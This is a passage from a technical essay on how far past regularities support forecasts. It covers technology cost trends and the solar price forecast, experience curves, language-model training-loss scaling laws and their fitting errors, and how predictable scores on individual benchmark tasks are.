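The 6,391 hindcasts are also far from independent. Two ten-year forecasts made a year apart share nine of their ten years, so a large shock in those years makes both inaccurate. Most of the hindcasts also come from a few long series, because the number of possible forecasts grows roughly with the square of a series' length until the 20-year limit takes effect. The 79 years of data on American milk account for 1,270 hindcasts, a fifth of the total. The six longest series account for 3,500, more than half, and only nine series are long enough for a hindcast 20 years ahead.

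Farmer and Lafond accounted for the overlap by simulating artificial histories with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real ones, making the same overlapping forecasts from them, and recording how much the results varied by chance. They also found that giving every technology equal weight did not change the overall results. However, the simulation treats the technologies as independent. Many of the chemical series come from a single book published in 1972 and cover much the same years, and the chemicals presumably depended on some of the same raw materials. The effective number of cases for estimating the size of forecast errors is therefore probably below 53.

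Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the observed ones, so the match in overall size is not independent evidence. When they estimated θ from the yearly changes in each series instead, the weighted average was only 0.25, and the tests rejected that value. Something other than autocorrelation, such as drifts that change over time, may therefore be inflating the errors, and the larger θ may be compensating for it. Still, a single value had to fit the errors at 20 horizons and the shape of their distribution, and it could easily have failed. A stricter test would estimate θ from half of the technologies and check the coverage of the intervals on the other half.

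### The solar forecast and what happened

Farmer and Lafond ended by forecasting future solar module prices. The 33 yearly price changes up to 2013 gave a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15, from which they estimated a chance of about 5% that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They also imagined a rival technology that starts at a third of solar's price and does not get cheaper on average. Solar has an even chance of being cheaper than this rival after 11 years, in 2024.

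The same formula gives a range of prices for 2024. The median is $0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 11), or $0.27 per watt. For the spread, τ + τ²/m is 11 + 121/33, or 14.7, and the full correction for autocorrelation raises this to 26.6. Multiplying by K² gives a variance of 0.60 in the log price, which is a standard deviation of 0.77. The 95% prediction interval runs from $0.06 to $1.24 in 2013 dollars, a factor of 4.6 on either side of the median.

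Module prices were around $0.10 per watt in the third quarter of 2024, according to *Fall 2024 Solar Industry Update* (Feldman, Zuboy and colleagues, 2024), a presentation from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. That is about $0.075 in 2013 dollars, because US prices in general rose by roughly a third between 2013 and 2024. Module prices had fallen by nearly 20% a year, about twice as fast as the trend. The median forecast was 3.6 times the actual price, but the actual price was within the 95% interval, near its lower end.

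How surprising the outcome looks depends heavily on θ, as the table shows.

| Autocorrelation (θ) | 95% interval for 2024, in 2013 dollars | Chance of $0.075 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (simple random walk) | $0.09 to $0.84 | 1% |
| 0.25 (average of the separate series) | $0.07 to $1.05 | 3% |
| 0.63 (fitted to the hindcast errors) | $0.06 to $1.24 | 5% |

The simple random walk's interval would have missed the outcome. Farmer and Lafond widened the interval to match errors on other technologies, which kept the outcome inside. This is some evidence in favour of pooling, but it is only one outcome, and an interval whose upper end is 20 times its lower end is hard to miss. A calibrated forecaster would see a result at least this far from the median, in either direction, about one time in ten. The median forecast also erred in the opposite direction from the optimism in the hindcasts.

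The result depends on which price is used. Feldman and colleagues report that the average module price in the United States was $0.31 in the second quarter of 2024, nearly three times the global spot price. The U.S. price is about $0.23 in 2013 dollars, not far below the median forecast. The global price is the better comparison because the United States taxes imported panels and the original series was not limited to American sales, but it comes from different sources than the 2013 price. The long-run series in Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) also combines sources, using Farmer and Lafond for 2004 to 2009 and benchmark prices for modules sold in Europe from 2010.

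Prices can also differ from costs. Feldman and colleagues attribute the low prices of 2024 partly to overcapacity in module manufacturing, and note that polysilicon, the main raw material, was selling for less than it cost most manufacturers to produce. Some of the fall may therefore be temporary, but the random walk treats every shock as permanent and would start the next forecast from $0.10. The fitted line would predict a jump back towards the old trend, which would be wrong if most of the fall lasts.

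### Time or experience

A trend over time does not explain why costs fall. In 1936 Theodore Wright found that the cost of making aeroplanes fell by a constant proportion each time cumulative production doubled. This relationship is called an experience curve, or Wright's law. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues tested it on 51 technologies, nearly all from the earlier dataset, in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). They again worked with yearly changes, this time assuming that the change in log cost is proportional to the growth in log cumulative production, plus a shock.

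In the error formula, future shocks still contribute τ, but the τ²/m term becomes the square of the total future growth in experience divided by the sum of the squares of each past year's growth. If experience grows by r every year, past and future, this is (τr)²/(mr²), which is τ²/m again.

Wright's law did only slightly better than the trend in time, even though Lafond and colleagues gave it the true future production, which a real forecaster would not have. When one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount. The results were similar because cumulative production, the measure of experience, grows very smoothly. Magnesium production, for example, had a yearly volatility of 0.63, but the volatility of cumulative production was only 0.21. When experience grows at a nearly constant rate, cost plotted against experience has almost the same shape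 as cost plotted against time. For solar modules, log cost fell by 0.121 a year while log experience rose by 0.318. Dividing one by the other gives an exponent of −0.38, or a 23% fall in cost for each doubling of experience, and fitting the experience curve directly gives the same result.

Thousands of successful hindcasts therefore cannot show which of the two laws is true, just as five successes at one laboratory cannot distinguish a local law from a general one. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the pace. If production causes costs to fall, a government can make solar power cheaper by subsidising it, but if costs simply fall with time, a subsidy would not change the trend. Lafond and colleagues stress that the data establish only a correlation. Lower costs may also increase production, since cheaper products sell more. The same problem arises with trends in AI, because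 newer models have also been trained with more computing power.

Their paper is also relevant to the problem with θ. Lafond and colleagues set their autocorrelation parameter to 0.19, the average of the estimates from the separate series, instead of fitting it to the forecast errors, and the errors were still compatible with the model. This is a fairer test than the earlier one, although it uses largely the same data. Fitting the parameter to the errors would have given about 0.4, but the value changed with m and with the longest horizon included, which they took as a sign that the model is not quite right. They also warn of a strong sample bias, because the series come from published examples of experience curves, and researchers rarely publish a curve for a product that never became cheaper.

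Official projections still rely on experience curves, often without a tested error range. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA, 2025) estimated that the full cost of installing large solar plants falls by 33.8% worldwide with each doubling of capacity. Its regional estimates range from 18.9% in South America to 49.1% in Europe. IRENA calls the cost projections based on these rates "indicative, rather than predictive".

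### What an AI metric would need

A stable unit may be the hardest requirement to meet for AI capabilities. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same product in any decade, while television sets change, and Farmer and Lafond believe that their forecasts would have been more accurate if every series had used units as stable as the kilowatt-hour. AI benchmarks change too, as developers correct errors, replace questions and retire tests that have become too easy, and each change can break the series. Percentage scores also do not suit a random walk with constant drift, because they cannot exceed 100.

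Pooling forecast errors requires many series whose shocks are at least partly independent. A bad year for milk producers, for example, had little to do with a bad year for transistor makers. But fifty AI benchmarks mostly measure the same few models, and one unusually strong model raises scores on nearly all of them at once, so they would supply many forecast errors but a much smaller effective number of cases.

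Testing more models does not necessarily make up for a short record. In a random walk, the estimated drift is the last value minus the first, divided by the time between them, so the values in between cancel out. Twenty models released over two years determine the slope no better than the first and last alone, although the others help to estimate K. With two years of data and a forecast four years ahead, τ + τ²/m is 4 + 16/2 = 12, and two-thirds of that comes from uncertainty about the slope. If the scatter between models is mostly measurement error, a fitted line describes the data better than a random walk, and the extra models do help. The choice between a random walk and a fitted line greatly affects the width of the forecast, but a short series gives little basis for choosing. Most of the cost series were also too short for the standard statistical tests.

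Finally, the outcomes take years to arrive. With m = 5 and yearly data, one hindcast five years ahead requires 11 values, so a metric first recorded in 2020 would yield its first five-year forecast error in 2030, provided its units never changed. Quarterly data would allow earlier hindcasts, but only over shorter horizons.

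## Training-loss scaling laws: how repetition made a regularity credible

Training loss avoids two problems that make AI benchmarks hard to forecast with Farmer and Lafond's method. Loss keeps the same unit as long as researchers use the same test text, and they can create new cases by training more small models instead of waiting years for outcomes.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gives the actual next token a probability of 1/10, its loss on that token is ln 10, or 2.30. The model's loss is the average of these values over a long text, normally one that researchers kept out of the training data.

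### The curve

As a function of the computation used in training, C, the loss approximately follows

L(C) = E + A/C^α

The floor E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. The amplitude A is the height of the curve above the floor at one unit of compute, and the exponent α determines how quickly the excess over the floor shrinks as compute grows. If the floor is 1.8, the amplitude is 1.2 and the exponent is 0.15, the loss is 3.0 at one unit of compute, 2.65 at ten and 2.40 at a hundred. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the excess by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71.

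Zhao and Ren (2026) show in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that halving the excess loss above the floor takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, where α is the exponent of the power law. That is about 100 times for an exponent of 0.15 and about a million times for 0.05. They also stress that the power law describes only a middle range. With too little training data, a model can do no better than guess, and close to the floor, its loss can barely fall further.

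### How the cases accumulated

Theorists had long expected errors to fall as a power of the amount of training data, with an exponent of 0.5 or 1. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, tested this at the Chinese company Baidu on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained models on increasing amounts of each dataset, roughly doubling the amount each time. Errors followed a power law in all four domains, as expected, but the exponents were between 0.07 and 0.35, smaller than expected. Better model designs lowered the errors without changing the exponent. Hestness and colleagues concluded that researchers would have to measure the exponent for each application.

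Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), mainly at OpenAI, extended the range in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models ranging from 768 parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) to 1.5 billion, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponents were 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. All these models came from one group and one collection of web text, so they are far from independent cases. But far fewer curves look like a power law over a factor of ten million than over a factor of 100, so the wide range made the regularity more credible. The fitted law had no floor, so it cannot hold indefinitely, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

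Later that year, several of the same researchers tested other kinds of data. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that loss followed a power law with a floor for images, video, mathematics problems and pictures paired with text. They estimated the floor from a series of model sizes and again from a series of compute budgets. The two estimates were 3.12 and 3.13 for small images, but 0.28 and 0.14 for mathematics. They could not obtain a meaningful estimate of the floor for language, even with data from the largest models of the time.

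Henighan and colleagues also estimated how the best model size grows with compute. In their ten estimates, one of which came from the earlier work on language, the best size grew as compute raised to a power between 0.64 and 0.75. They described this exponent as nearly universal. After ten successes in ten trials, Laplace's rule gives an 11/12 chance that the next estimate will fall in the same range.

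The next major estimate, for language, was about 0.5. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that developers should increase model size and data at the same rate. With 1,000 times more compute, the best model would be about 155 times larger and trained on 6.5 times more data under Kaplan's exponents, but about 32 times larger and trained on about 32 times more data under Hoffmann's.

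Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their conclusion on a new model, Chinchilla. They trained it with the same amount of compute as DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, but gave it 70 billion parameters and four times as much data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. It could easily have lost, so this one result is stronger evidence about how to divide compute than another hundred small models on a smooth curve would have been. It doesn't show that the exponent is exactly 0.5, because an exponent of 0.45 or 0.55 would also have favoured a smaller model than Gopher.

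OpenAI went on to forecast GPT-4's loss itself by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and it describes the match as highly accurate. If the curve had bent anywhere in those four orders of magnitude, the forecast would probably have missed. But this is a single forecast that OpenAI chose to publish after it succeeded, and it was plotted without an interval, so it doesn't test coverage.

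### One form, different numbers

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups both had long, smooth power laws, but they disagreed about how to allocate compute. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, summarise later work that traced the disagreement to how the two groups counted parameters, how they raised and lowered the learning rate during training, and a few other settings. Every model in a series shares such choices, so training more models the same way makes the curve smoother without removing the error. This is how ten estimates from one laboratory could agree so well on an exponent that failed for language.

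*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) checked the numbers in the most detail. Hoffmann's group had estimated the best model size in three ways, the third of which was to fit the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Because compute is roughly proportional to N × D, the formula implies that the model size with the lowest loss for a given amount of compute grows as compute to the power β/(α + β). Besiroglu and colleagues, who worked at Epoch AI, did not have the original data, so they recovered data for 240 models from a published chart by reading off the position and colour of each point, then refitted the formula.

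| Quantity | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| Model-size amplitude, A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| Model-size exponent, α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| Data amplitude, B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| Data exponent, β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Growth of best model size, β/(α + β) | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.018 |

Hoffmann's group had reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the last quantity. The refit gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times wider. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of models, an interval as narrow as the original would require about 50² × 240, or 600,000, training runs. The original interval was too narrow because the code averaged the errors over the models instead of adding them. This made the errors so small that the fitting program stopped before it had found the best values.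 It also stopped early when the group refitted the curve to resampled data to obtain the interval, so the values barely moved from their starting points and the refits agreed almost perfectly. One of the lead authors later confirmed this explanation.

The correction supported the group's practical advice to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. The group's other two methods had implied roughly that ratio, and Chinchilla was trained at it, but the original formula implied about 70. The refit formula gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and also found the advice robust.

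However, the two sets of numbers give considerably different loss forecasts. At Chinchilla's size and amount of data, the original formula gives a loss of 1.92 and the refit gives 1.97. If both model size and data grow a hundredfold, which takes 10,000 times as much compute, the loss falls by 0.17 under the original formula and by 0.13 under the refit. According to Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, Epoch AI had earlier used the original law to estimate how much compute a model would need to write scientific papers that human judges could not tell from real ones. That estimate extends the curve far beyond the range of the 400 models, where an error in the floor matters most.

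Even without programming mistakes, the data may not determine the curve's constants. In the earlier example, the curve with a floor of 1.8 and an exponent of 0.15 falls from 3.0 at one unit of compute to 2.23 at 1,000 units. A curve with a floor of 1.6, an amplitude of 1.4 and an exponent of 0.117 passes through the same two points, and the curves differ by at most about 0.02 over that range. But the first curve reaches a loss of 1.95 at about a million units, while the second reaches it at about 146,000.

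Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, ran the standard fitting procedure on four published sets of models, then searched for other curves that fitted each set at least as well. Far beyond the data, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best set and 146 in the worst. Poor fitting caused some of this spread, since the standard procedure's error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. But in an artificial example, two curves with errors within 1% of the minimum still gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75.

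Researchers are also still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) compares several candidates on the same models. Two versions of Hoffmann's law each explain 99.5% of the variation in one set of results, but one has three times the other's error on models far outside that set.

### Counting papers

Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that 45 described their results with a power law. Laplace's rule turns this into a probability of 46/53, or 87%, that the next scaling paper will contain a power law, which is different from the probability that a power law will predict the next model. Most of the papers that reported how many points they fitted used fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. Over a short range, a curve with three adjustable constants can fit almost any smooth decline.

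Readers can rarely check the fits. Only 28 of the papers described how they fitted the curve, 19 provided analysis code, and 17 released the models or their scores. These omissions can hide errors like the early stop in Hoffmann's program, which outsiders found only because a chart happened to contain enough information to recover the data.

Publication bias makes the count even harder to interpret, because a group whose losses scatter may blame its training settings and try again with new ones, or drop the project. Suppose only half of all scaling studies find a power law, but those that do are 7.5 times as likely to be published. On average, 45 of every 51 published papers would then report one. We can't estimate the strength of this bias from the survey, which covers only published papers. The six papers that didn't report a power law also may not have failed to find one, since some of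 them drew a trend line without giving a formula.

Most of the 45 papers also study transformers, and many use Kaplan's or Hoffmann's formula, so the effective number of independent cases is well below 45. Nobody can calculate that number without knowing how strongly the results depend on these shared choices. A forecast announced before the training run ends is stronger evidence than another fitted curve because nobody can adjust it afterwards to match the result. Such forecasts avoid publication bias only if developers also report the ones that fail.

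An explanation of the curve would provide support that doesn't come from counting. In one simple model that Zhao and Ren describe, text contains a few common patterns and many rare ones, and a language model learns each pattern when it first encounters it. If the patterns' frequency and their value for prediction both fall as powers of their rank, the loss from patterns not yet seen falls as a power of the amount of data. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculate the data exponent from two measurable properties of text, which are how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. They report a close match with models trained on two text collections, without fitting any constants. If the result holds for larger and more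 varied collections, forecasters will have a reason to expect a particular exponent on new text.

### Intervals from refits and from held-out runs

Researchers usually estimate the uncertainty of a scaling law with a bootstrap. Besiroglu's group drew 240 models at random with replacement from their set of 240, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and fit the curve to this new sample. They did this 4,000 times and calculated the standard errors in the table from the spread of the results.

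The spread measures how much the fitted curve would change with a different sample of models. This makes it a kind of confidence interval, but a forecaster needs a prediction interval. Bryant and Liu warn in *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) that the bootstrap interval keeps shrinking as researchers add models, even if the formula is wrong. In one of their tests, they fitted Hoffmann's formula to networks that classify handwritten digits, holding out the 10% of runs that used the most compute. Over 200 resamples, the typical error on the held-out runs was 0.331 in the logarithm of the loss, or a factor of about 1.4, and 95% of the refits had errors between 0.328 and 0.334. The refits agreed closely despite this large error. Hoffmann's formula assumes that a model sees each piece of data once, but these networks trained on the same images many times.

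Bryant and Liu propose conformal prediction, which bases the width of an interval on the formula's past errors on runs it was not fitted to. Suppose a developer has 100 training runs and wants to forecast a larger one. She sorts them by compute, fits the formula to the smallest 40 and predicts the loss of the other 60. She records each error as the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the actual loss. She then fits the formula to the smallest 45 and predicts the other 55, and continues in steps of five until she has fitted it to 85 and predicted the last 15. This yields 375 errors.

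For a 90% interval, she cuts off 5% of the errors at each end. Bryant and Liu's formula puts the cutoffs at the 18th smallest and 18th largest of the 375 errors. If these are −0.01 and +0.04, and the forecast for the new run is a loss of 2.00, the interval runs from 2.00 × e^(−0.04) to 2.00 × e^(0.01), or 1.92 to 2.02. It extends further down than up because the scaling law has more often predicted a loss that was too high than one that was too low.

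The runs she holds out to test the formula must lie in the direction of the forecast. If she chose them at random, most would fall between fitted runs that used less compute and fitted runs that used more, and the errors would show only how well the formula interpolates. In Farseer, a public collection of 400 language-model results, Hoffmann's formula had a typical error of 0.9% when a random fifth of the results was held out. When the tenth that used the most compute was held out, the error was 2.2%. An interval based on the random test would have been much too narrow for forecasting larger models. Similarly, someone who wants to forecast the effect of more data has to hold out the runs with the most data.

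Bryant and Liu also used held-out runs to compare formulas. Their formula adds a term for overfitting, when a large model memorises a small dataset, and caps the loss at that of a model that has learned nothing. They tested it against five others on nine sets of runs, holding out either the runs with the most compute or those with the most data. It had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and in those the best rival's error was typically 1.5 times as large. On Hoffmann's models, its error for the runs with the most compute was 0.8%, compared with 2.3% for Hoffmann's formula. The comparisons overlap, however. On the smallest set, which has only 35 runs, every formula has identical errors in both tests, apparently because both hold out the same four runs. On a set of small models trained on children's stories, the new formula had more than twice the error of the best rival when predicting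 the runs with the most compute.

The most demanding test used seven Farseer models with 1.7 to 5.4 times more compute than any of the 400. The new formula predicted losses close to the actual ones, with narrow conformal intervals. Hoffmann's formula predicted losses that were too high, with wider intervals. Seven outcomes are too few to test whether 90% intervals have the right coverage. If the outcomes were independent, all seven would fall inside the intervals about 48% of the time with a true coverage of 90%, and about 8% of the time with a true coverage of only 70%.

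Conformal intervals guarantee coverage only if the new error is exchangeable with the recorded ones. The 375 errors in the example come from just 60 runs, and the 15 runs that used the most compute supply ten errors each, so the errors overlap much as Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts did. A greater problem is that the actual uncertainty grows with the distance of the forecast, but the method multiplies every forecast by the same two factors. The interval is therefore as wide in percentage terms for a run with twice the compute as for one with 10,000 times the compute.

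Suppose the developer knows the loss floor and the loss of her largest run, and estimates the exponent at 0.15, give or take 0.02. The table shows the share of the excess loss that would remain after further increases in compute.

| Compute relative to largest run | Exponent 0.13 | Exponent 0.15 | Exponent 0.17 | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 1.10 |
| 100 times | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 1.20 |
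| 10,000 times | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 1.45 |

An error in the exponent is multiplied by the logarithm of the distance, just as an error in the yearly trend of a technology's cost is multiplied by the number of years. If the excess at the largest run is 0.4 and the floor is 1.8, exponents of 0.17 and 0.13 give forecasts of 1.88 and 1.92 at 10,000 times the compute, a difference of about 2%. Forecasting the compute needed to reach a given loss is much harder. Cutting the excess to a quarter takes about 3,500 times the compute with an exponent of 0.17 and about 43,000 times with an exponent of 0.13. A developer who triples her compute every year would reach these amounts more than two years apart. OpenAI could therefore predict GPT-4's loss accurately from much smaller models, while equally good fits in Mlodozeniec and Frei's data disagreed widely about the compute needed for a target loss.

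The developer could make the interval widen with distance by sorting the held-out errors by how far each prediction extrapolated. But she can only measure errors over distances that her own runs cover. If her largest run used 1,000 times as much compute as her smallest, she has no errors from forecasts that reached 10,000 times beyond the data.

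## Task performance: whether 18 regular cases out of 46 support a scaling law

To predict what a model will be able to do, a developer needs to forecast its scores on downstream tasks, which test abilities such as answering questions about a text. A forecast of the model's loss isn't enough. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) reported accurate forecasts of the average score over many tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined the same results task by task and found a regular curve on only 18 of 46 tasks, or 39%.

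### Forecasting an average

Gadre's group trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three text collections called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They forecast task performance in two steps. A power law like those in the previous section gives the loss, L, from the model's size and the amount of training data. Another formula then converts the loss into an error rate averaged over a set of tasks:

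average error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

The constant ε is the error rate of a model with a very high loss, while k and γ determine how quickly the error rate drops as the loss decreases. If ε is 0.85, k is 5 and γ is 1, the average error is 76% at a loss of 4.0, 60% at 3.0 and 44% at 2.5.

For each text collection, they fitted this formula to six models and used it to forecast the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took about 20 times as much compute as the six together. The forecasts were off by 0.05% of the actual value on RedPajama, 0.14% on C4 and 2.94% on RefinedWeb. Another forecast, for a smaller RedPajama model trained on far more text, was off by 3.6%.

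The closest of these matches is partly luck. Its miss of 0.05% is at most 0.05 percentage points, but one of the tasks in the average has only 32 questions, so one more correct answer on it would have moved the average by 0.18 points. When Gadre's group left the largest of the six models out of the fit, the miss on RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. Still, four forecasts within 4% are good evidence that the average is predictable for this group's models. They are weaker evidence about other models, because all four shared the same code and tasks.

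The average covered 17 of the 46 tasks in a standard test collection. Gadre's group kept a task if at least one of their 154-million-parameter models scored 10 percentage points or more above chance, which means at least 35% on a test with four answer choices. They wanted to leave out tasks on which small models could only guess. This selection did not create the result, since the forecast for the average over all 46 tasks also missed by less than 3%.

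Individual tasks were much harder to forecast. On the four tasks that Gadre's group reported for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, the forecasts missed by between 2% and 82%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, they missed by 26% for models trained on RedPajama, 80% for C4 and 82% for RefinedWeb. These misses are relative to the actual error rate, so if that rate is 30%, an 80% miss means a forecast of either 54% or 6%.

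The average score across tasks can be predictable even when scores on individual tasks are not, because some of the scatter cancels out. If scores on 17 tasks each scatter independently by 10 points around their own curves, their average scatters by only 2.4 points. But someone who wants to know whether the next model can write a working program or answer medical questions needs a forecast for that specific task.

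### Six kinds of curve

Lourie and colleagues plotted each task's scores against the loss and sorted the 46 plots by eye. They called a task predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a transformation of the loss like the one above. They divided the other 28 tasks into five categories.

| Category | Tasks | Scores as the loss improves | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 18 | Follow the simple curve | HellaSwag, SQuAD (finding answers in a text) |
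| Trendless | 9 | Show no clear change | MathQA, identifying languages |
| Noisy | 7 | Scatter widely around any trend | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), simple arithmetic |
| Nonmonotonic | 6 | Change direction | CommonsenseQA, COPA (choosing a cause or effect) |
| Inverse | 4 | Get worse | Two parts of a law school admission test |
| Breakthrough | 2 | Stay low, then rise steeply | Computer science algorithms, PubMed QA |

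Breakthroughs have attracted the most attention. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", on which small models score near chance and larger ones far above it. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two co-authors argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 70% to 80% to 90%, the chance of a correct answer goes from 3% to 11% to 35%. Scoring each token separately would show steady progress. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), later research found that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it. Only two of the 28 irregular tasks are breakthroughs.

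Some of the other 26 results may be due more to the tests or the models than to the tasks. Six of the nine trendless tasks have fewer than 250 questions, and two have only 60. At a score of 50% on 60 questions, chance typically moves the result by 6.5 points, which is enough to hide a gentle trend. One of the noisy tasks, SIQA, had a wrong answer key in the software that Gadre's group used. Lourie and colleagues say they excluded SIQA from their analyses for this reason, but it is still among the 46. The largest model plotted had 6.9 billion parameters, and scores that look flat may start to rise beyond that size.

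### A probability for the next task

With a uniform prior, observing 18 predictable tasks out of 46 gives a 19/48 chance, or about 40%, that the next task will be predictable. Jeffreys' prior gives 39%. Under the uniform prior, there is a 95% chance that predictable tasks make up between 26% and 54% of the population that the 46 represent.

The 46 tasks are not independent. They include four pairs of near-duplicates, such as HellaSwag with and without worked examples in the prompt, and arithmetic with and without spaces between the symbols. In all four pairs, both versions were in the same category. Counting each pair once leaves 16 predictable tasks out of 42, which gives 17/44, or 39%. The probability barely changes, but the range around it should be somewhat wider. All the tasks also share the same 104 models, so an oddity in how Gadre's group trained them could affect many plots at once.

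A narrower reference class changes the estimate much more. Gadre's group selected 17 tasks on which small models already score well above chance. Of these, 11 are predictable in the later sorting, compared with 7 of the other 29. The same rule gives 12/19, or 63%, for a new task that passes the group's test, and 8/31, or 26%, for one that fails it. The group selected the 17 before anyone had sorted the plots, so the difference cannot come from choosing tasks with regular curves. A forecaster can apply the test in advance by training a small model and checking its score. If she uses the overall 40%, she will be too pessimistic about tasks that pass and too optimistic about the rest.

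### Who decides what counts as regular

Lourie and colleagues did not state how close to the line a task had to be to count as predictable. Robertson (2025), in *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, tested how much their judgement mattered by having o3, an OpenAI model, sort the same 46 plots four times. One run used very strict instructions, and the other three used instructions meant to follow the original definition. Two of those three runs had identical instructions.

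| Sorting | Predictable tasks | Chance for the next task | 95% range for the underlying share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, strict instructions | 3 | 8% | 2% to 18% |
| Original sorting | 18 | 40% | 26% to 54% |
| o3, original definition, one wording | 23 | 50% | 36% to 64% |
| o3, another wording, first run | 24 | 52% | 38% to 66% |
| o3, same wording, second run | 30 | 65% | 51% to 77% |

The counts here are totals from Robertson's task-by-task table. Depending on how a success is defined, he gives a range of 3 to 27 successes in one place and 3 to 30 in another. The rule of succession gives probabilities from 8% to 58% for the first range and from 8% to 65% for the second. In both cases, the definition of a success changes the estimate more than sampling error does. Testing more tasks would reduce the sampling error but not the disagreement between definitions.

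The check also has weaknesses. It is a blog post, its only new rater is a language model, and that model found 24 predictable tasks in one run and 30 in the other with identical instructions. The model apparently worked from figures in which Lourie and colleagues had already grouped the plots by category, which could have influenced its answers. The strict run is especially doubtful because the model rejected HellaSwag and SQuAD, and two of the three tasks it accepted were ones that Lourie and colleagues had called noisy. Without that run, the estimates range from 40% to 65%, a spread about as wide as the sampling range for the original count.

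Leaving out the strict run, o3 and the original sorting agreed that 14 of the 46 tasks were predictable and 16 were not. They disagreed on the other 16, which include all seven noisy tasks and both breakthroughs. Whether a noisy upward trend is regular depends on how much scatter a forecaster can tolerate, and a breakthrough follows a smooth curve that is hard to extrapolate. No run accepted any of the inverse or trendless tasks. So at least a third of the tasks were irregular under every definition tried. The original 39% is a low count of predictable tasks, since only the doubtful strict run found fewer.

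Robertson recommends a numerical criterion, such as requiring the fitted curve to explain at least 90% of the variation in the scores. That would make the sorting reproducible, but a curve that fits known results well may still forecast new ones badly. All four tasks for which Gadre and colleagues reported individual forecasts are on the predictable list, including HellaSwag, where forecasts missed by up to 82%. The HellaSwag plot looks regular when it includes all the models, but the six models used in the fit were not enough to determine the rest of the curve.

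Counting successful forecasts again requires a cut-off for success. The four tasks and three text collections make 12 forecasts, of which three came within 10% of the actual error rate and seven came within 20%. The rule of succession turns these counts into probabilities of 29% and 57%. Farmer and Lafond avoided a cut-off when forecasting technology costs by recording how far off each forecast was. A forecaster could do the same for tasks if she had enough forecasts.

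### The same task in another set-up

The count of 18 also depends on how Gadre's group trained and tested its models. Lourie and colleagues compared those models with a collection that Ian Magnusson and colleagues released in 2025. Ten tasks appear in both. Lourie's group took 200 saved models, with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, from the newer collection and measured the loss of all the models from both collections on the same text. Gadre's and Magnusson's groups had used different model designs, prompts and question formats, and in a few cases a different number of answer choices.

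Three of the ten tasks behaved differently in the older and newer results. CommonsenseQA went from a nonmonotonic pattern to a clean curve. BoolQ lost its visible trend because the newer models covered too narrow a range of losses to show it. Performance on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, improved in both sets of results, but the shape of the curve and the amount of scatter differed greatly. Only CommonsenseQA clearly changed from irregular to regular, so the three changes are not equally serious.

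If seven of ten tasks kept their behaviour when the set-up changed, the rule of succession gives the next task an 8/12 (67%) chance of doing the same, with a 95% range of 39% to 89% for the underlying share. But this estimate treats a change to any new set-up as exchangeable with the one change in the data. For estimating how much set-ups vary, the sample size is two, however many tasks the set-ups share.

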